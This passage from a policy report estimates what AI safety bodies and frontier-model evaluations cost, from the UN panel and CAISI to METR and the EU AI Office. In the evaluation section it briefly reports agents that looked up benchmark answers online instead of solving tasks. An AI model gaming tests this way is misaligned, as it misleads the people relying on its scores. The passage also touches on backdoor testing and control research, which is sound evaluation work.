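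A full annual report will take longer. Over a 44-week working year, with one in-person meeting and the same weekly effort, each panel member would work 49 days and each staff member 110. The members' time would be worth $1.96 million and the staff's about $1.85 million. The total of $3.8 million is about three-quarters of the $5 million at the bottom of Curl's range, and it excludes travel, translation and printing. A panel that had to pay for this time in cash would probably need at least $5 million.

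A rougher estimate for the British-backed report assumes that 100 experts each gave five unpaid days worth £600 a day, and that the secretariat employed five people at a full cost of £100,000 each a year. The experts' time would then be worth £300,000 and the secretariat would cost £500,000. Adding the contracts brings the total for the edition to about £1.6 million, twice the value of the contracts alone. The number of experts is known, but their days and daily rate, and the secretariat's size and cost, are assumptions. A secretariat of ten would add another £500,000.

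Free labour also affects who can take part. A professor with a permanent post can give a day a week more easily than someone paid by the hour, and a member from a poor country may need help with travel, which the General Assembly asked donors to provide. Employers also become donors if they let members do panel work during office hours. Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. At the rates above, those companies would be giving the panel $196,000 worth of time a year, though the UN would not list them as donors.

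### How independent the money leaves the experts

The UK government controls the report's budget, but the arrangement is meant to keep it from influencing the text. DSIT gave Mila the contract without competition, partly so that the writers would answer to Bengio and not to the department. Bengio chooses the writers, decides the report's final scope and manages the drafting. The UK government says that neither governments nor industry influenced the content of the first edition, although civil society and companies commented on drafts.

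This separation has limits. A British minister appointed Bengio, and a minister agreed to extend his appointment by 12 months for the second edition. A government that disliked the findings could decline to renew the chair or the contract without changing the text. There is no sign that Britain has used this power, but the writers and their readers know it exists. Because DSIT awarded the contract directly, it never compared Mila's price with anyone else's, and most of the money went to Mila, which Bengio founded. DSIT prepared an assessment of conflicts of interest before the second contract.

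The UN's arrangement relies on having several donors, so that none can control the panel by threatening to leave. This works only if no donor supplies most of the money. If four donors gave $250,000 each, losing one would cost the panel a quarter of its donations. If one gave $940,000 and the others $20,000 each, losing the largest would cost it 94%. The last page of the report would list the same names in both cases, so it wouldn't show whether the panel depended on one donor.

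The Omidyar Network Fund raises a more specific concern because it is a donor to the panel and may have a financial interest in companies whose products the panel assesses. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment organisation, announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a Guardian disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN has since acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

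An interest of this kind does not show that a donor changed anything in the report. Tucker and colleagues, who are among the panel's sharper critics, say explicitly that the missing details are not evidence of capture. The three drafting staff from the United Nations University answer to the panel on the content, and the panel's findings need no UN approval, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. These arrangements limit the UN's influence but not that of donors, and publishing four amounts and their conditions would take almost no effort.

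Tucker and colleagues go further. They propose pooled or ring-fenced contributions, so that nobody can match one government's money to one piece of work, and a firewall between the panel's science and ODET, which has its own policy aims. The Digital Cooperation Fund could pool the money, since it already exists and has an AI governance programme. However, ODET is one of the UN bodies that take part in the fund, and the two people who raise money for the panel also work for ODET. Using the fund would weaken the link between donor and output but make the panel more dependent on ODET, so the firewall would matter more.

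### Which arrangement is more likely to last

Britain has promised to provide the secretariat for the safety report until governments agree on "a suitable long-term international home". When DSIT repeated this promise in early 2025, it expected talks at the UN and among the national AI safety institutes to inform the choice. The secretariat was still in the British institute when the second edition came out a year later. A lack of money is unlikely to have delayed the move, because a new host would need about £780,000 for writing and translation plus the cost of a small secretariat, which many governments could easily afford. Governments would still have to agree on which country or organisation should host the report.

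Until then, the report's future depends on short-term commitments from the British government. The Mila contract lasted ten months, and the chair's extension lasted twelve. A spending review or a change of minister could end the report, and no other country is obliged to pay for the next one.

The UN panel has a firmer mandate but weaker finances. Its members serve three-year terms, and their first annual report is due at the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The General Assembly may review the panel at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, and decide whether it should continue on its present terms. Even if it does, the panel could lose most of its ability to work, because donors can stop paying and UN bodies can take back their staff.

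Britain pays a team of specialist writers to produce the International AI Safety Report, which concentrates on the risks of the most capable AI. The UN panel's members are unpaid and also cover subjects such as agriculture, culture and the economy. Merging the report into the UN panel without its contracts would replace paid writers with volunteers who already have an annual report to finish. Bengio is involved in both projects, so his departure would disrupt them whoever was paying.

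Regular UN funding would give the panel the most stable income. The $3.8 million in the estimate above equals about 0.12% of the UN budget proposed for 2026, and roughly half of that sum covers the time of staff the UN system already employs. Governments would have to add the money while cutting thousands of other posts. The United States, which owes the largest share of the regular budget, let the resolution creating the panel pass by consensus in August 2025 but objected six months later when the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members.

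## What national AI safety institutes cost

Unlike the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, a national AI safety institute has to pay most of the people who do its work, and it tests models year-round.

In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that a fully equipped US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would cost $84 million a year, and it put a limited version at $26 million. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. IFP explains its method in enough detail to reconstruct most of the $84 million, but the steps it describes add up to somewhat less.

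### What CAISI has now

IFP counts about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. Congress appropriated $10 million of that. The other $5 million is half of a $10 million loan covering 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology.

Both parts of CAISI's funding are less secure than they look. Federal Budget IQ quotes the congressional agreement as giving CAISI "up to $10,000,000" out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, so NIST could give it less. The loan was for a narrower purpose, mainly tools and good practice for evaluating models that could be misused. IFP includes it because that work overlaps with CAISI's current tasks. Once the loan runs out, CAISI will again have at most $10 million.

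For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $27 million, made up of an $11 million base and a $16 million increase, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. The increase was the only one for any programme in a request that would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST expected to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it, rising to twelve and five by 2029.

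*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a later presentation from NIST's budget office, shows CAISI's budget rising from $11 million to $28 million, about $1 million more than the earlier figure. The extra million is probably an arithmetic error. The slides seem to give CAISI the full $17 million proposed increase in NIST's AI budget, but almost $1 million of that is an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work.

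The request is close to IFP's estimate for a limited center, which would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards but have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. IFP points out that the administration prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and that the government was largely unprepared for these models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

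### From four workstreams to $84 million

IFP sorted CAISI's tasks under the government's AI Action Plan into four workstreams and estimated how many people each would need. It consulted members of AI evaluation organisations and compared its numbers with staffing at similar institutes. It then assumed that each person would cost about $350,000, based on a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8.

The salary is the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. IFP took the multiplier that converts salary into all-in cost from NIST's 2025 spending. That year, NIST's internal operations, excluding research contracts, grants and contracted services, cost 1.78 times as much as its salaries.

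Dividing the cost of each workstream by $351,360 gives almost exact whole numbers, so these are very probably the staff numbers that IFP used:

| Workstream | Main tasks | Cost | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | Hire leading researchers, run hackathons, work with the Pentagon's research agency | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | Build tests for national security risks, write standards for secure data centres and incident response | $24.6 million | 70 |
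| Monitor AI and run evaluations | Test new American and foreign models, study how other countries use AI | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Distribute findings and work with others | Shape international standards, help companies protect their models | $10.2 million | 29 |
| All | | $52.0 million | 148 |

IFP adds one leadership, operations or other support position for every six to ten technical staff. Applying that ratio to all 148 people adds 15 to 25 positions and raises the cost to between $57.3 million and $60.8 million. Other overhead adds 10%, bringing the cost to between $63.0 million and $66.9 million. Contracts and grants add 10% of that sum and compute adds 8%, for a total of $74.3 million to $78.9 million.

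That is $5 million to $10 million short of $84 million. To reach $84 million, CAISI would need about 184 people, including 36 in leadership and support, or one for every four other staff. Perhaps IFP counted the leaders separately from the support staff. IFP also says in its summary that CAISI needs "at least" $84 million but in its appendix that it needs "up to" that amount, so it is unclear whether the figure is a minimum or a maximum.

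For a staff of 184, salaries and overhead would cost $71.1 million, contracts and grants $7.1 million, and compute $5.7 million. The total is about $456,000 per employee. At that rate, CAISI's current $15 million would support 33 people, and the $27 million request would support 59.

The number of staff has the largest effect on the total and is the hardest part to check. Nearly half of the 148 would develop evaluations and standards. IFP expects much of that work to come early, because finished tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", and staff could then switch to running them. This seems optimistic when models improve so quickly, since a test that every new model passes no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. IFP also says that many more people could usefully work on testing for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger), which it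 calls an open research problem.

Other choices keep the estimate low. IFP assigns few people to testing general abilities, because companies already do this well. It expects other departments to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and their staff would not appear in CAISI's budget. If those departments were too busy to help, CAISI would have to hire its own specialists or leave the tests undone.

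### How NIST would spend its increase

NIST's plan for the $16 million is an official check on the $350,000 figure. It lists 34 new posts, most for scientists and engineers paid $143,913 or $169,279 a year. Three administrative posts pay $77,771. The average salary is about $145,500, a quarter less than IFP assumes.

But the other costs per person are higher. NIST expects to fill the posts gradually, so it budgets for 25 full-time equivalents in the first year, with $3.7 million for pay and $1.4 million for benefits. Without outside research, services and grants, which IFP also left out, the increase is about $9.6 million, or $382,000 per full-time equivalent.

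This includes $1.8 million for equipment and $1.9 million for communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges. Some of that money may be for compute, which IFP prices separately. Without those two items the cost is $232,000 per full-time equivalent, so $350,000 is towards the upper end of the range of NIST's figures.

NIST would also pay outsiders to do a much larger share of the work. Outside research, services and grants account for $6.5 million, or 41% of the increase, compared with about 8% of IFP's total for contracts and grants. An institute that relies on contractors can have fewer employees, but it still needs staff who know enough to choose the contractors and check their results.

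The new posts would cost more after the first year. Employing all 34 people for a full year would add $1.7 million in pay and benefits to the first-year budget. If NIST kept its other spending the same, the $16 million increase would have to grow to almost $18 million in 2028.

### What happens if compute or pay costs more

IFP allows $5.7 million for compute, about 7% of the $84 million, but evaluations can become much more expensive when models work on long tasks and evaluators repeat each task many times. Pay is also uncertain. IFP's rate overstates what administrators earn and understates what senior researchers would expect, and IFP acknowledges that CAISI would need special pay authorities to compete with industry for those researchers.

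The totals below all assume 184 staff, with one or two other assumptions changed in each row. The doubled salary of $390,400 is an illustration, not a measure of what companies pay. Contracts are 10% of staff and overhead costs in every row, and compute is 8% except in rows that change it.

| Assumption | Total per year |
|---|---|
| IFP's assumptions | $84 million |
| Compute equal to 30% of staff and overhead costs | $100 million |
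| Compute equal to 30% of the whole budget | $112 million |
| Salaries doubled, other costs per person unchanged | $131 million |
| Salaries doubled, compute equal to 30% of staff and overhead costs | $155 million |

If benefits and other costs doubled along with salaries, the total would be $168 million even with compute at 8%. That is unlikely, because some costs, such as office space, do not rise with salaries.

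An institute also wouldn't need to pay everyone a company salary. Doubling pay for only the 30 most senior people would add about $7.6 million, or 9%, to IFP's total. Getting permission would probably be harder than finding the money, since the government would have to accept that some evaluators earned far more than the officials they reported to.

### What Congress has decided

By early December 2026, Congress had not settled CAISI's budget for fiscal 2027, which had begun on 1 October. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the relevant spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November. Negotiations were still under way, and temporary funding was due to expire on 11 December, according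 to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

Temporary funding normally continues at the previous year's rate. For CAISI, that would mean up to $10 million a year, without the loan that covered 2025 and 2026. An institute in this position can hardly offer permanent jobs based on a $27 million request.

The wider NIST budget makes a large increase for CAISI harder. According to Gates and Szakal, the House bill would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, 14% less than in 2026 and slightly less than the administration requested. CAISI is funded from the same account, so giving it more would mean deeper cuts to other laboratories unless Congress raised the total.

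IFP suggests that NIST could move some money to the center itself, because its leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of the laboratory programmes account. The gap between the $27 million request and an $84 million center is $57 million, or about 8% of the administration's request for that account. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-time expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. It could pay for equipment or a short period of testing, but it is poorly suited to salaries, which recur every year.

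Private donors could also contribute. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work. The foundation would spend donations on extras such as fellowships, while Congress would fund CAISI's core work. This division makes sense because CAISI tests the products of potential donors.

A separate House bill would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. The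 committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress.

The $20 million is less than the administration's request, while Obernolte's $100 million is almost a fifth more than IFP's estimate for an equipped center. Obernolte also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. If the limit stayed and was low, a larger budget would mostly pay for contracts. The committee approved the bill unanimously in June, but none of that summer's AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

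Three broader bills would change the work the government has to pay for. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills' powers but gives no budgets. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave testing to independent verification organisations.

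Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would employ far more evaluators. If CAISI placed ten people in each of five companies, those 50 people would cost about $23 million a year at IFP's total cost per employee, or most of the $27 million request. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew, and would need more staff to measure that growth. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months, giving Congress time to provide the money and CAISI time to recruit.

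With independent verifiers, the regulator would not need to run every test, but it would still have to set the rules and check the verifiers' work. Developers would probably pay for the testing, so the total cost to society might be no lower, and the verifiers would depend on income from the companies they assessed.

### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. It has more than 100 technical staff, and teams for policy, operations and strategy. At the exchange rate Curl used in 2024, £66 million is about $87 million, close to IFP's $84 million. IFP used the British institute as one of its models for staffing, so the match is weaker support for IFP's figure than an independent estimate would be.

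| Institute or plan | Period | Sum | Staff | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, money available | Fiscal 2026 | About $15 million | 33 at IFP's cost per employee | Evaluations, research and standards |
| CAISI, House authorisation bill | Fiscal 2027–2032 | $20 million a year | Limit on technical experts | A legal basis for the center |
| CAISI, limited (IFP) | Per year | $26 million | 57 at IFP's cost per employee | Basic evaluations and baseline standards |
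| CAISI, administration's request | Fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 34 posts more than in 2026 | More rapid testing and published evaluations |
| CAISI, equipped (IFP) | Per year | $84 million | About 184 | All tasks in the four workstreams |
| UK AI Security Institute | Per financial year | £66 million | Over 100 technical staff, plus other teams | Testing before and after release, safety research, grants, advice to governments |

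The two institutes do different work on similar budgets. The British institute does more of its own research, including on how to keep control of a model that does not behave as intended and how AI could influence people's views. It is also arranging more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. IFP's version of CAISI would focus more on technical standards and on monitoring foreign AI.

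The British budget also excludes some in-kind support. The institute has priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion. If it used 2% of that capacity and the machines lasted five years, its share of their purchase price would be £6 million a year, before electricity. An institute without such access would have to rent computing power or run fewer tests.

IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it spent the same fraction of its government budget on it as Britain does. That is almost ten times the dollar value of Britain's £66 million, which implies that the American government's budget is almost ten times Britain's, a ratio that looks too high.

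The comparison would be a poor guide even with better figures. Testing a given model costs about the same for a large country as for a small one, so a government four times as large does not need four times as many evaluators. It might want to test more models or protect more kinds of infrastructure, but those are reasons to add particular tasks to the budget. IFP's $84 million estimate is much more useful than its $850 million one because it starts from tasks.

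### What an international body could share

The clearest way to save money is to avoid repeating tests. Suppose ten countries each hired 39 people for monitoring and evaluations, the number IFP assigns to that work. At $456,000 per employee, they would spend $178 million a year. A joint team of 60, plus three people in each country to pass on the results, would have 90 employees and cost $41 million a year. Developers would also not have to arrange ten sets of tests for the same model.

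The countries would not save the whole difference, because each would probably keep some evaluators to check the joint results or to study its own concerns, such as how a model performs in its language. Building tests together might save more than running them together, since much of the work of building a test is the same however many institutes use it.

An international body could also leave out some of the work IFP includes. It would have no reason to represent American interests in standards organisations, advise American intelligence agencies on what to collect or help American companies compete abroad. The 109 people who develop and run evaluations would be the core of its staff, although some of them also do national work. Adding 18 support staff, one for every six of them, gives 127 people and a budget of about $58 million at IFP's rates. That is near the bottom of Curl's range of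 $50 million to $500 million for political coordination.

The $58 million estimate still depends on services that NIST already has. NIST's plan for 34 new posts includes no extra rent, for example, because the new staff can use its existing premises. A new organisation would need secure offices, a payroll system, lawyers and people to handle contracts before it could test anything. A host country might provide the building free, as Britain houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. The body might also need more compute if it lacked privileged access to a national computing programme. Setting compute at 30% of staff and overhead costs would bring its budget to about $69 million, before any rent.

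Borrowed staff could reduce the cash needed. IFP mentions temporary assignments to CAISI from other agencies, some of which would keep paying the staff they lent. If governments lent an international body 30 of its 127 employees and kept paying them, the body would save more than $10 million a year at IFP's all-in staff cost, but like the UN panel, it would risk losing those employees.

Access to models might be harder to arrange than funding. The British institute works closely with companies to test leading models before release, and CAISI needs agreements with developers to test models that are not openly available. Neither budget includes a figure for this cooperation. A company has reasons to stay on good terms with its home government, which buys its products and writes the laws it must obey. It would have less reason to give the same access to an international body, especially one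 that included rival countries, unless its own government required it to.

Classified information is a further limit. National institutes can work with weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, where a realistic test may contain dangerous secrets. Governments will not share those secrets with every member of a large organisation. The international body could leave such tests to national institutes and accept their findings, which would save it the cost of specialists and secure facilities. But on the risks that worry them most, the other members would have to trust results they could not check.

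## What it costs to evaluate a frontier model

A planner can also build an institute's budget from the cost of one third-party evaluation, in which someone other than the developer tests a model. That cost has five parts: building the tests, running the model on them, timing skilled people on the same tasks, having experts analyze the results, and providing secure access to the model and to company information. No published price seems to cover all five, but public figures exist for most of them. On the assumptions below, one evaluation costs between $85,000 and just over $1 million.

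### Running the tests

Usage fees are the best-documented part of the cost of evaluating a model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks scored in a common way. The models worked as agents, taking many steps with tools such as a web browser. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 at September 2025 prices, or about $1.84 per attempt and $4,400 per model.

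Some models cost far more or less than the average to evaluate. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives costs for seven of these benchmarks. The median costs of a run add up to about $800, and the most expensive runs add up to $7,630. Evaluating a frontier model will usually cost closer to the higher figure, because companies tend to charge more per token (the small pieces of text by which they bill) for the most capable models. In the leaderboard's tests, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $75 per million output tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.40.

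The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, also affects cost and accuracy. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need web research, one combination of model and scaffold cost $2,828 and got 28.5% right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6% right, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). An evaluator who tries only one scaffold may therefore underestimate a model, but trying each additional scaffold means paying for another full run.

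A single run is also weak evidence. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's performance can fall from 60% to 25% if it has to succeed consistently over eight runs. Running the leaderboard's tests eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to $320,000. Epoch AI's *Funders* reports that the organization received $600,000 for compute in July 2026. That would pay for 15 sets of tests like the leaderboard's if each test were run once, but fewer than two sets if each were run eight times.

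Evaluators can save money by using fewer tasks. Ndzomga kept only those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The remaining tasks still ranked new agents reliably but predicted their scores much less reliably. This limits the savings for safety testing, where the main question is whether a model can do something dangerous, which a ranking doesn't answer. The method also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, had only four. Tests for dangerous abilities may have the same problem if most earlier models fail nearly every task.

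### Building tests and interpreting results

GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000 to build. Before the leaderboard's shared software existed, adapting a single existing benchmark could take a person-week. IFP uses an all-in staff cost of $350,000 a year for CAISI, which is about $8,000 per person-week, assuming 44 working weeks a year. At that rate, setting up nine benchmarks would cost about $72,000, more than the fees for all 21,730 attempts.

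Evaluators also have to check how a model got its score. Kapoor and colleagues used AI to search their agents' logs and found that some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks. After spending a significant amount on testing one scaffold, they also found that leaked data had invalidated its results. IFP expects evaluators to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it failed because of a flawed question or succeeded by brute force.

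The closest thing to a disclosed price for a commercial audit comes from Britain. The AI Security Institute paid the non-profit SaferAI about £63,500 in 2025 to review the institute's risk assessment methods, according to Find a Tender, the government's procurement site. The review included no model testing. The institute also awarded a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for outside evaluations from October 2024 to March 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025). Some of that money may have gone to the evaluators, and the contract lists no price per test.

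The EU's AI Office has bought a larger package. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the tender at €9.08 million in six lots, while licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gave an estimated value of €9.33 million after bidding opened. Five lots each cover one kind of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and wider social harms such as discrimination. The sixth, worth €1.08 million, pays for software to test agents. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists €1.8 million for loss of control and €1.2 million each for manipulation and social harms, which leaves €3.8 million for weapons and cyberattacks together.

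Under the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, contractors for the five risks must hold workshops on how harm could occur, build private tests, adapt public ones, brief officials, and do more complex evaluations when the AI Office asks for them. The winning group for weapons risks has three main members and three subcontractors and will work for three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). If all the contracts last three years and the AI Office assesses ten models a year, the €9.08 million comes to about €300,000 per model.

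METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, spent $8.2 million in 2024, about half of it on pay, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Several technical staff earned more than $200,000. METR now lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy staff. Dividing its total spending by the number of models it tests would overstate the cost of an evaluation, because METR also develops new methods and does other research.

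### Timing skilled people

A test score is more informative if evaluators know how long the same task takes a person. METR uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Most of the tasks used for the original measure took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Many of those tasks have since become too easy for models.

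In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. The following illustration of how this affects the cost of human comparisons assumes 50 tasks, with two attempts at each by people paid $300 an hour.

| | One-hour tasks | 27-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 50 | 50 |
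| Human attempts per task | 2 | 2 |
| Hours per attempt | 1 | 27 |
| Total hours | 100 | 2,700 |
| Cost at $300 an hour | $30,000 | $810,000 |

The hourly rate comes from a similar estimate in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), which a METR researcher wrote in a personal capacity. It estimates that two attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million, or just over $300 an hour. At $100 an hour, the longer tasks in the illustration would cost $270,000. Attempts that people abandon would raise the total, and they are probably more common on tasks that take most of a week.

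Evaluators already avoid some of this expense by estimating how long tasks take humans. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Two attempts at each of the other 26 would take at least 416 hours and cost about $125,000 at the same rate. However, using estimates makes the measured time horizon less certain, especially for the most capable models.

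### Why the price keeps changing

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. If that continued, by late 2027 an evaluator would need tasks that take a person about 270 hours. Timing people on fifty such tasks would cost $8.1 million, and a single attempt would take one person almost seven weeks of full-time work.

Using the old tests for longer doesn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at over 80% of METR's earlier tasks, which left too few difficult ones to measure the limits of its abilities. Its estimated time horizon was 12 hours, but the upper end of the confidence interval was 60 hours. A METR researcher warned that a new benchmark could become too easy for models before its designers finished it.

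Tests of some abilities also need human judges, because a computer cannot check the answers. In one of METR's newer tests, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An evaluator repeating such a test for every new model would have to pay experts each time, whereas it can reuse measurements of how long people took on a fixed set of tasks.

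Evaluators can also measure how much a model helps people with their work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

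The cost of human time in this kind of study doesn't rise automatically as models improve, because the number of hours is fixed. At $300 an hour, each participant would cost $2,400, and 40 would cost $96,000. But the pilot compared two models on one task, so it can't show what either could do alone or in other fields. A study of risks from biological weapons could also take months and require participants with laboratory skills.

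### Getting access

Testing a public model requires little more than an account. An evaluator who wants to know how a company uses its models internally, or whether its safeguards work, needs confidential information and staff who can interpret it.

METR had such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and described which important evidence it could not discuss.

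This kind of access costs money for secure equipment, legal agreements and staff time on both sides, but METR has not published a price. Redactions also prevent the public, including other experts, from checking most of the important evidence, so a second opinion would require another evaluator to negotiate the same access.

### From one evaluation to a yearly budget

A yearly evaluation budget is the number of models, times the evaluations per model, times the cost of each evaluation. The table gives a low and a high cost for one evaluation. In the low case, an evaluator runs existing kinds of tests on a public model. In the high case, the evaluator examines one kind of risk in depth, with long tasks and confidential access.

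| Part of the cost | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Building tests | $10,000 ($100,000 shared by ten models) | $400,000 ($2 million shared by five models) |
| Usage fees | $8,000 (one run of seven benchmarks) | $76,000 (eight runs at $9,500) |
| Human comparison | $3,000 ($30,000 shared by ten models) | $162,000 ($810,000 shared by five models) |
| Expert analysis | $64,000 (two people for four weeks) | $320,000 (five people for eight weeks) |
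| Secure access | None | $100,000 |
| Total | $85,000 | $1,058,000 |

The usage fees come from published prices. The low case uses the most expensive runs Ndzomga recorded, and the high case uses Hugging Face's figure for PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce 20 research papers. The $2 million for building tests is roughly equal to the EU's contract for loss of control. The staffing, the cost of secure access and the number of models that share each set of tests are assumptions.

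The low case assumes ten models a year with one evaluation each, and costs $850,000. The high case assumes 20 models and a separate evaluation for each of the EU's five kinds of risk, or 100 evaluations, and costs about $106 million, about 125 times as much. The high case would need about 90 people for analysis alone, while two could do the analysis in the low case.

The cost of an evaluation depends more on how many models a set of tests can serve than on usage fees. In the high case, the cost would rise by 80%, to $1.9 million, if the tests were out of date after two models instead of five, and fall by about a quarter if they lasted for ten. Doubling the usage fees would add only 7%.

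Existing budgets fall between the two cases. The $38.3 million a year that IFP proposes for developing and running CAISI's evaluations, excluding support staff and compute, would pay for 36 evaluations at the high price or 450 at the low one. METR's 2024 spending would cover fewer than eight at the high price. The EU's budget of about €300,000 per model is much closer to the low case, even though it covers all five kinds of risk. Either the contractors will do much lighter work than the high case assumes, or the AI Office's own staff will do much of the work.

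### What these totals leave out

Developers often give evaluators free use of their models. METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. The leaderboard's runs used 2.5 billion tokens, at an average of $16 per million. At that price, an evaluator that used 100 billion free tokens a year would need another $1.6 million a year if developers stopped providing them.

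The totals also assume that evaluators test each model once for each risk, but a company may use a model internally for months before release and keep changing it. Testing one such model monthly for a single risk would cost $12.7 million a year at the high price, although repeat tests would probably be cheaper because the analysts would already know the model.

Testing safeguards is also separate work. Evaluators try to get a model to do things its developer has forbidden, and if they fail, they may only have stopped too soon. The budget therefore depends on how much effort evaluators expect from a real attacker. The totals also exclude the time a developer's employees spend answering questions and preparing access.

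### The audits Illinois will require

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The law, SB 315, was the first US state law to require this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). There seems to be no official estimate of what the audits will cost.

The cost will depend largely on what auditors have to examine. Checking whether a company followed its own published safety procedures mostly requires interviews and documents. A team of three working for eight weeks would cost about $190,000 at IFP's staff rate, close to the $200,000 audit fee Curl assumed. If auditors also had to test the company's models for several risks, the audit could cost several million dollars. Five million dollars would cover little more than an hour of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of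 2026.

Money is therefore unlikely to be the main difficulty for the largest companies. Qualified auditors may be harder to find. Timing is another difficulty, because at the pace Kinniment and colleagues measured, time horizons would grow about tenfold between annual audits, and a company could release several models in that time. An annual audit can check how a company manages risk, but it cannot replace tests of each new model.

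### Who should pay

Developers create the need for evaluations and can afford them, so it makes sense to charge them. Income from fees grows with the number of models and protects an evaluator from governments that dislike its findings or cut its budget. Curl considers several hundred thousand dollars affordable for companies that can build their own frontier models.

Evaluators may want to please the companies that pay them. METR has refused such payments for this reason, and 99.7% of its 2024 revenue came from contributions. But METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff and that limited fundraising constrains its hiring. Barnes also acknowledges that free access to models creates a conflicting incentive. At the time, METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits,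 but its current policy excludes donations from employees of frontier companies.

Public funding removes the commercial relationship, and governments already fund some outside evaluators. METR has a contract with the EU's AI Office and support from Britain's AI Security Institute. But a government may want favourable results for a company it sees as a national asset, and it can cut an evaluator's budget without explaining why. Having several funders would be safer than having one, as with the UN panel.

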